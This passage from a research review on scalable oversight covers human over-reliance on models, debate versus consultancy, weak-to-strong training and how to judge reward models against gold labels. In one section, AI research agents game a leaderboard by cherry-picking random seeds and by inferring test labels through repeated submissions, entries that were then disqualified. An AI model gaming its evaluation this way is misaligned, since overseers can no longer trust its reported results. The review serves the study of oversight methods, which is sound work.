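Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people more favourable conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions and could spend about 20 minutes searching the web on each one. Before searching, they read GPT-4's answer, which was correct 75% of the time, and its explanation. Half of the participants also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

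The list did not help. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, searching the web made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. A long explanation with a false conclusion usually contains many true statements, and participants may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one of them. The effect persisted in a second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for every correct answer.

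Ten other people answered the same questions using the web but no AI, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are a small sample, but the results are consistent with the idea that seeing the model's answer brings both good and bad researchers closer to the model's accuracy.

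Both studies used models that are now old, and a stronger model would make the comparison harder for the participants. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on knowledge, fact-checking, reading and deception-detection tasks. The model scored 68.9% and individual people scored 43.5%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added no more than about 9 points. The best rule the researchers found, based on how confident each side was, added 0.4 points.

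Xu and colleagues then selected the 191 questions on which the model was least confident, where human judgment should help most. People saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of about one question. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

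Set side by side, the studies that report all three scores look like this:

| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 73% (with web access) | 75% | 74% (with web access) |
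| Xu and colleagues, model's least confident questions | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |

Only the 2022 experiment shows people working with the model clearly outperforming the model alone. The other results fit a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, cited by Recchia and colleagues. The review found that when the AI was better than the people at a task, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

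Expertise reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When a physician's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up the other 35.4%.

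A supporting citation raised the same physicians' adoption of correct advice from 34% to 77%, but lowered their resistance to incorrect advice from 92% to 35%. They seem to have treated a citation as a reason to trust the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found something similar with model-written explanations. On answers that summarized or combined information, people who saw an explanation relied more on the AI and were slightly less accurate than people who had only the source document.

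### Hearing both sides

If people defer to a model because they hear only its side, one remedy is to let them hear the other side too. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge chooses between them. This should help if false claims are harder to defend than to expose. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

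Julian Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison between debate and consultancy in 2023. Their debaters and consultants could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models of different strengths as the debaters and consultants. In both studies, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Many of the errors in Michael's human consultancies occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In Khan's experiments, as Recchia and colleagues describe them, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate, whereas making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

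These results favour debate over a weak alternative. The consultant is wrong half of the time by design, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Open consultancy is a harder comparison, in which the consultant gives its best answer, as a real assistant would. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always accepts it scores 75%, and debate is useful only if it raises the score further. Recchia's participants worked with this kind of assistant. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

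In a small test of this idea in their first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. They improved no more overall than the other participants, but they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with weak models as judges produced the same pattern. Their own analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but reading both sides may help most when the model is wrong, which is when over-reliance does the most damage.

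In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 participants across five experiments, using ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant then chose between two specific statements, one of which fitted the false belief. In the main experiment, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

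Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, as one would expect if a consultant who argues each side equally often is about as persuasive when wrong as when right. When the researchers combined individual judgments by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Voting had not helped before the debate because too many members of each group were wrong in the same way, but it helped once the debate had changed some of their minds. A further group discussion did not improve accuracy.

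This is the best evidence so far that a model's arguments can move people from a false belief towards the truth. Their final accuracy was still low, since guessing between two statements gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose correctly on about 85% of the statements before seeing any debate. A developer who trusted the model would get far better labels by asking it directly. The case for debate therefore depends on situations where nobody knows whether to trust the model.

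Debate was less reliable when models replaced human judges. Carro and colleagues instructed several models to hold either the true or the false general belief. When the judges held the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. An instructed belief may behave differently from one a person has held for years. Even so, developers who replace human raters with models can't assume debate will correct the models' errors as it corrected some of the human participants'.

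### Asking the non-expert smaller questions

Another approach asks non-experts for a series of small decisions instead of a verdict on the whole answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planning a website. The system breaks the plan into a tree of decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each one. Users can also say they don't know or don't care. The system uses each preference in later questions, then writes a professional requirements document.

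The researchers started from documents based on real websites and measured how many of the original requirements each new document met. With GPT-5 as the writer, the new documents met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary free-form conversation. Most of the evidence comes from 37 cases in which one language model played the user and another did the scoring. The researchers also hired one non-expert to work through ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions.

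Zhou and colleagues removed one of Bowman's relaxations by training a model on the non-expert's reactions. They penalized the model that asks the questions whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". In the setting used for training, this penalty alone raised the share of requirements met from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward based on the original requirements raised it to 55.9%.

The gold standard in this experiment is what the user wants. Users may struggle to express what they want or to see what follows from it, but they are the authority on it, and the simulated user had the full list of requirements in its instructions. Small, easy questions can draw out this knowledge. They would help less with a rater who believes that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because that rater would also answer the small questions about mirrors wrongly.

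## Weak-to-strong experiments on factual questions

Most sandwiching studies stop once people and a model have produced their labels, but weak-to-strong experiments go on to train a model on imperfect labels. A small language model supplies those labels instead of people, which makes it practical to repeat the experiments with many models and tasks. Burns and colleagues introduced the design at OpenAI in 2023.

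### The procedure

The researchers start with a set of questions that have gold labels and divide it in half.

1. They train a small pretrained model on the gold labels of one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor answers the questions in the other half. Its answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels.
3. They train a large pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This model is the strong student.
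4. They train another copy of the large model on gold labels, which gives the strong ceiling.
5. They score all three models on separate test questions.

Burns and colleagues turned each of their language datasets into yes-or-no decisions. A multiple-choice question about broken mirrors, for example, would become one item per answer option, and the model would judge whether that answer is correct. The weak supervisor labels each item with a probability, so it might give "seven years of bad luck" a 0.7 probability of being correct. Correct and incorrect items are about equally common, so guessing scores about 50%.

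Step 1 has no counterpart in ordinary training on human judgments, because raters don't study correct answers to similar questions before they start work. The weak supervisor's errors are those that remain after it has trained on such answers.

### Large gains on language tasks, small ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

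| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the student was only somewhat larger |
| ChatGPT reward modelling (predict which answer people preferred) | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

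Only some of the 22 language datasets test factual knowledge. The full set includes science questions, but also grammar, sentiment, ethical judgment and reading comprehension, so the typical PGR is a result for language tasks in general.

Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chat assistants, gave the poorest result. Its gold labels are human preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would show agreement with people rather than factual accuracy. Burns and colleagues raised PGR on this task by 10 to 20 points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels. They list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

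PGR doesn't account for the strong model's accuracy before training, so some of these gains may not come from the weak labels. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also put five worked examples with gold labels in the prompt instead of training the model. For the largest models, this was competitive with training on gold labels on many tasks, so these models could already do those tasks with only a few examples. On chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors were more accurate than their supervisors but less accurate than they had been before training.

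### How much the student copies

A student that fitted its weak labels perfectly would repeat all of its supervisor's errors and have a PGR of 0. Plain training should lead to this outcome with unlimited data, but real students train briefly on a limited number of examples. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against gold labels often rose early in training and then fell. On reward modelling, the fall began well before the student had seen every example once, so it can't have come from memorizing repeated examples and came instead from the student learning to predict its supervisor's labels.

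On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. Finding that point required gold labels. A developer without them could instead choose the stopping point by agreement with held-out weak labels, but when the researchers did this, the gain was about 10 points smaller.

The rate at which student and supervisor agree also shows whether the student repeated the supervisor's errors. Suppose that on 100 two-answer questions the supervisor is right on 70, the student is right on 78, and the two give the same answer on 80. The student must have repeated 16 of the supervisor's 30 errors, corrected 14 and added 6 of its own. If it had repeated none, the two could have agreed on at most 70 questions. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many of their experiments, so their students repeated some errors.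 Larger students repeated fewer than smaller ones, although a larger model has more capacity to learn to imitate its supervisor.

The students' internal activations contained information about the correct answers that did not show up in the answers they gave. Researchers measured this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on gold labels reached 72% accuracy on the original large model and 78% on the student, which was the same model after training on weak labels. The 78% was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers and not far below the 82% achieved by full training on gold labels. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even where it still gave the supervisor's answer. However, training the probe required gold labels, so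 this result helps explain the student's errors more than it offers a way to fix them.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by changing the quantity that training minimizes, which is called the loss. Plain training uses the cross-entropy (CE) between the student's probability and the weak label, a penalty that is smallest when the two are equal. The confidence loss adds a second penalty:

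loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

The rounded answer is 1 if the student's current probability is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The threshold is set for each batch so that exactly half of the items round to 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

This is equivalent to training on a blend of the two targets. Suppose the weak label gives the mirror superstition a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.4, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.75. The student's answer rounds to 0, so the blended target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Plain training would push the student's probability up towards 0.7, but the confidence loss pushes it down towards 0.175.

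If the student had started at 0.6 instead, its answer would have rounded to 1 and the target would have been 0.925, higher than the weak label. The confidence loss thus strengthens whichever answer the student already leans towards. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, but does harm on questions where the student leans towards the same wrong answer as its supervisor.

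With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. The moving threshold also uses the fact that half of the items are correct, and the researchers consider it practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

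The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The two models come from different developers, whereas the supervisors and students in the original study shared their pretraining data. On four of the 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21, so the basic result doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or on shared pretraining data.

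The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. This method beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither of two significance tests on the size of the improvement reached the usual threshold (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). This is consistent with the earlier study, in which the method also had little effect on models of about this size. EleutherAI also tried relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy on the new labels, and discarding the 10% of labels that a probe disagreed with most. Neither change consistently helped.

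EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap to the strong ceiling is mostly what the model learns from gold labels, and no method that only elicits what the model already knows could close it.

### Filtering out unreliable labels

Another option is to keep the training method the same and discard weak labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the weak supervisor was most confident about, and found that this helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but not when 70% to 80% were.

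Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a more elaborate filter, a small neural network that estimates the probability that the weak supervisor's answer is right from its internal activations. To train the network, they ran the supervisor on MMLU and used the gold labels to mark each answer right or wrong. They then applied the filter to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and SciQ consist mainly of science questions, and SocialIQA covers everyday social situations. For each benchmark, the student trained on up to 2,000 of the supervisor's labels that the filter rated highest, without any gold labels from that benchmark.

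In one series of experiments, OLMo2-1B supervised the much larger OLMo2-13B. Unlike the supervisors in the OpenAI study, it had no prior training on gold labels. The accuracies below are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (1B) | 43.1% |
| Untrained baseline (13B) | 73.8% |
| Student trained on unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% |
| Student trained on filtered weak labels | 80.9% |
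| Strong ceiling (13B trained on gold labels) | 81.2% |

For the student trained on unfiltered labels, the two standard scores lead to opposite conclusions:

PGR = (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 83%

recovery over the untrained baseline = (74.7 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8) = 12%

Almost all of the model's lead over its supervisor came from pretraining, and the weak labels added less than one percentage point. Before it saw any labels, the model would already have had a PGR of 81%, so the high PGR after training overstates how much weak supervision helped.

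The 12% is an average too, and it hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.4% | 54.2% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| SciQ | 86.6% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| SocialIQA | 62.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 70.3% |

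Training on unfiltered weak labels improved the student on four benchmarks but lowered its accuracy by 11 points on OpenBookQA. Leaving out OpenBookQA raises the average recovery from 12% to about 70%. On OpenBookQA alone, recovery is −77% but PGR is 45%, because even after losing 11 points, the student is far more accurate than its supervisor.

OLMo2-13B is also an unusually bad case. For the other seven students that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested, recovery with unfiltered labels ranged from 48% to 91%. In the most striking example, a supervisor that averaged 52.6% accuracy raised Qwen3-14B from 79.4% to 86.0%, one point below the 87.0% it reached with gold labels. Labels from a supervisor that is wrong nearly half the time can evidently improve a much more accurate model, as one would expect if the labels mainly show the model what the task is.

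Supervision by a weaker model can also lower the student's accuracy. When Gemma 3 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, the student's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.0%, slightly below the supervisor's 43.5%.

With the filter, all eight students finished within one point of the same model trained on an equal number of gold labels. This is an impressive result for data selection, but weaker evidence about learning from wrong labels, because few wrong ones remained. On average, about 93% of the labels the filter selected from OLMo2-1B were correct, as were about 97% of those from the Qwen3 supervisor.

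The filter may also have been trained on some of the answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report an MMLU training set of about 100,000 questions, but MMLU proper has fewer than 16,000. MMLU comes with an auxiliary training set of questions from other benchmarks. These include ARC and OpenBookQA, according to a copy of its documentation, GitCode's *cais mmlu*, and a copy of the data on Hugging Face has separate files for both. If the researchers used this set, the filter probably learned from gold labels for many of the questions it later had to judge.

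The filter's performance fits this explanation. AUC is the chance that the filter rates a randomly chosen correct label above a randomly chosen wrong one. For OLMo2-1B's labels, it was at least 0.996 on both parts of ARC and on OpenBookQA, but only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA. For the 13B student, filtering added 24.6 points on OpenBookQA, but 1.7 on SciQ and 1.1 on SocialIQA. This evidence is circumstantial, since the benchmarks differ in other ways. Still, SciQ and SocialIQA are probably the better guide to how the filter would perform on questions whose answers nobody has supplied.

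A developer would also struggle to build such a filter for human raters, because nobody can read their internal activations. The nearest substitute is to select labels by the rater's confidence. Selecting by the weak supervisor's confidence gave the 13B student a recovery of only 18%, and this method would not filter out the wrong labels of a rater who is sure that broken mirrors bring bad luck.

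### An automated search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for training methods. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing findings. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000.

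Several of the leading methods give more weight to what the strong model already believes, as the confidence loss does. One of them, which reached a PGR of 0.78, begins by asking the untrained strong model for its preference in several wordings, with the two responses in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on each kind of comparison and combines the two sources by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being the better one, but the supervisor chooses B and is right 60% of the time on such comparisons. The revised probability for A is

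(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

so the corrected label still favours A. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 31% and the label would favour B. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its own predictions then help to correct them again.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so part of the 0.97 may come from choosing whatever happened to score best on those test questions. Wen and colleagues report that some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one with the highest score. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

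Tests on other data are more informative. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second method the team tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the strong model's untrained judgments were much poorer.

The researchers also tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The method relies on the base model's existing preferences, and on that data they were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they could have drawn these preferences out better, for example by letting the model reason before choosing. One trial isn't enough to conclude that the method fails on large models.

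Changing the data can also undo ordinary weak-to-strong gains, without any automated search. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found a similar problem with reward models. Its best method matched a model trained on gold labels when tested on the kind of data used in training, but on new kinds of data it fell 5.5 points short of a model trained on gold labels for those kinds. Some of that shortfall comes from the change in data rather than from weak supervision, since a model trained on gold labels from one kind of data also loses accuracy on another. The paper tests such a model to separate the two causes. The distinction matters for developers because they often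 collect labels on questions that raters can handle and then use the model on harder ones.

### Where the analogy with human raters fails

A small model's errors may be much harder to copy than a person's. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often, which fits this idea. In experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their supervisors by more when the errors were hard to copy.

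Human misconceptions, by contrast, are common in pretraining text, so the high PGRs on language tasks may overstate how well a student model would resist them. Burns and colleagues propose testing this directly by having children of about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models.

Using several weak models as supervisors doesn't solve this problem. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical setting and shows that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student can absorb, not on their overall size. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Only gold labels can expose an error that all the supervisors share, because their answers agree on it.

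Pretraining leakage also weakens the analogy, because the students had probably already read many of the correct answers. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining by using hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining, as strong students. These students outperformed their weak supervisors only when they came from later in pretraining.

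Leakage matters less for common misconceptions than for knowledge that no one has written down, because experts have usually published the correct answer and a developer's model will have been trained on it too.

Some evidence suggests that weak labels can also bring out abilities for which pretraining supplied no human answers. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much stronger vision model that had been pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the strong ceiling 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 42%. The strong model had seen no category names during pretraining, but the differences between categories were visible in its pretraining images. A language model's training text may contain no comparable evidence about a fact that no one has recorded.

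## Comparing reward models and raters against gold labels

Developers usually evaluate reward models by their agreement with people, as the weak-to-strong experiments on reward modelling did. They set aside comparisons from raters whose judgments they didn't use in training, and count how often the reward model prefers the answer the rater chose.

### Why agreement cannot settle the question

Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false answer, and pick the true one in 70. A reward model agrees with them on 75 pairs. On each of the other 25, either the reward model or the raters must be right, but the agreement figure doesn't show which. Both of these results are possible:

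| | Reward model more accurate | Reward model less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 25 |
| Only the reward model right | 20 | 5 |
| Only the raters right | 5 | 20 |
| **Agreement** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Raters' accuracy** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Reward model's accuracy** | **85%** | **55%** |

The reward model's accuracy could be as low as 45% or as high as 95%. A perfect reward model would agree with these raters on only 70 pairs, so a developer who chose models by their agreement with the raters would prefer either model in the table to the perfect one.

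Testing on new raters shows whether the reward model has learned more than the habits of the people whose ratings trained it. It doesn't detect a shared misconception, because the new raters probably hold it too. On pairs where the majority of raters is wrong, the reward model's accuracy is 100% minus its agreement with the majority, so higher agreement means lower accuracy.

To compare the accuracy of raters and a reward model, an experimenter has to give both the same new pairs of answers and score their choices against gold labels. It also helps to ask the raters which answer in each pair they prefer and which they think is true. Their preferences show how accurate their training labels are, and their beliefs show whether a wrong label came from a factual mistake or from preferring the better-written answer.

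### What the early comparisons established

OpenAI's early work compared reward models with raters, but without gold labels. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then compared how often it agreed with raters to how often raters agreed with one another. The InstructGPT researchers made the same comparison in 2022. As described earlier, their reward model agreed with new raters about 70% of the time, close to the rate at which raters agreed with one another (about 73%).

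These comparisons showed that a reward model can predict a stranger's preference nearly as well as another person can. The method would have been of little use if the model had learned only the quirks of a few contractors.

A reward model could agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, even without any information they lack. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of raters prefer the same answer. Two raters chosen at random will then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, which is close to the InstructGPT figure. A model that always chooses the majority's answer will agree with a random rater 84% of the time. The 11-point difference comes from averaging out individual variation, and it is the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

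Raters also disagree for reasons other than error. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite agreement of only about 63% on HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They attribute such disagreement to differences in people's values, in how they read the instructions and in how they trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. The agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how often raters are right about facts.

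### Answers that a program can check

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which measures agreement and accuracy separately. To measure agreement, it uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. To measure accuracy, it uses questions whose answers a program can check, taken from five existing benchmarks. GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) test knowledge, and the other three cover mathematics, programming and following instructions.

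For each question, the researchers sampled 32 answers from the same model and used the benchmark's own checker to mark each one right or wrong. They then drew pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because both answers come from the same model, they tend to be similar in style, and the model made the mistakes without being asked to. Earlier benchmarks often created wrong answers by altering good ones, which can leave traces that a reward model learns to detect.

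The results show how far apart agreement and accuracy can be. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

| | Agreement with human votes | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy on GPQA | Mean accuracy, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 77% | 59% | 69% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 67% | 55% | 60% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 59.8% | 48% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 62% | 55% | 64% |

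OffsetBias has the second-highest mean accuracy of the reward models Frick and colleagues tested. The rule "always prefer the longer answer" is worse than chance at finding correct answers, yet it agrees with people slightly more often than OffsetBias does. Choosing between the two by their agreement with people would therefore mean choosing the length rule.

These scores date from 2024, and newer reward models may do considerably better. Even in 2024, a general model prompted to act as a judge did better on the knowledge questions than any of the reward models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer on 81% of the MMLU-Pro pairs and 63% of the GPQA pairs.

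Frick and colleagues report no human scores on the checkable questions. They assume that experts would always prefer a correct answer, which may be reasonable for experts but not for ordinary raters. For GPQA, we can roughly estimate how ordinary raters would score. If non-experts know the answers to 12% of the questions and guess on the rest, as in the earlier example, they would choose correctly in 12% + (88% / 2) = 56% of pairs. The best reward model's 59% is barely higher. But this calculation assumes that non-experts learn nothing from reading the two answers, and that the GPQA questions in PPE are as hard as the rest. Only a test with real raters could show whether they or the reward model are more accurate.

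That selection also makes PPE less informative about shared misconceptions. PPE generally excludes questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, with exceptions for benchmarks with few answer options. This removes questions that are too easy or too hard to distinguish one reward model from another, but it also removes most questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, as one would expect if it had absorbed a popular false belief.

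The researchers then used nine of the reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had Chatbot Arena visitors compare the resulting policies. A reward model's agreement with human votes predicted its policy's popularity better than its accuracy on the checkable questions did. This is useful to a developer who wants a popular model, but the final measure was again human preference, so a policy that repeated its users' misconceptions in a pleasing way could have done well.

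### Answers that two language models check

PPE's knowledge questions come from exams, whereas *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on questions that people had put to chatbots. Its factuality part has 475 of these questions. No program can check free-form answers to them, so the researchers used language models to create the gold labels.

The researchers collected ordinary answers and answers from models instructed to include subtle factual errors. Two language models then judged each answer independently. The researchers kept a label only if both models gave the same verdict, and they spot-checked examples by hand. Each test item has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

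| | Factuality score |
|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted as a judge) | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted as a judge) | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted as a judge) | 67.4% |

These 2025 scores are not comparable with PPE's, because the reward model has to rank the accurate answer above all three others. If those three comparisons were independent, a score of 84.6% would require about 95% accuracy on each.

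The ranking includes only models, so it can't show whether any of them is more accurate than human raters. The questions would suit such a test well because they resemble what raters see at work, but someone would first have to verify the gold labels, since two language models can make the same mistake.

How often two judges agree on a wrong label depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose each judge is right about 90% of the answers. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the answers and both wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. If half of each judge's errors are shared, both will be right on 85% and both wrong on 5%, so about 5.6% of the agreed labels will be wrong. Requiring agreement removes most independent errors but keeps shared misconceptions, as a majority vote among people does. A reward model built on a similar language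 model might share those misconceptions and score well for repeating them.

Using answers with deliberate errors avoids part of this problem, because the researchers know in advance that something should be wrong. RM-Bench, an earlier benchmark, uses this method for its 129 chat questions. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the wrong answers as GPT-4o's own answers with factual errors added. This reduces the need for a judge, but the original answer could still contain a mistake. The added errors may also be unlike misconceptions, which many people find convincing, because a model asked to invent an error may just change a date or a name. A reward model could reliably catch altered dates and still give a higher score to an answer that repeats the superstition about mirrors.

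### When the gold standard is another reward model

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports that labels from a very small model can train a policy better than human labels. Its measure of success, "gold reward accuracy", is not a comparison with gold labels, despite the name.

The researchers trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on 30% of the human comparisons in HH-RLHF and had it label the remaining pairs. On the combined dataset, it matched the human labels only about 64% of the time. They then trained the larger OPT-1.3B on those remaining pairs, using either the human labels or OPT-125M's labels. The training method adjusts the model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. In another version, they kept only the 30% of pairs on which OPT-125M was most confident. They repeated the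 experiment with two Qwen2.5 models.

| Labels used for training | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| All of the weak model's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| The weak model's most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Each figure is the gold reward accuracy averaged over the harmlessness data, the helpfulness data and the two combined. The most confident labels beat the human ones in all six individual comparisons.

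To calculate gold reward accuracy, the researchers used a separate, ready-made "gold" reward model to score two answers to each prompt, one from the trained policy and one from a version trained only to imitate preferred answers. The accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which the trained policy's answer scored higher. No expert, reference work or program checked whether either answer was true.

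For HH-RLHF, the gold reward model came from the series described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Its developers trained these models on 26 million preference pairs, selected using human judgments and language-model judges guided by people. The measure is therefore circular as a test of whether a model can exceed human raters, because it replaces one set of human preferences with a prediction of another, larger set. If most of the people behind the larger set believe that broken mirrors bring bad luck, the gold reward model may well favour that superstition, and a policy that learned to repeat it would appear to have improved.

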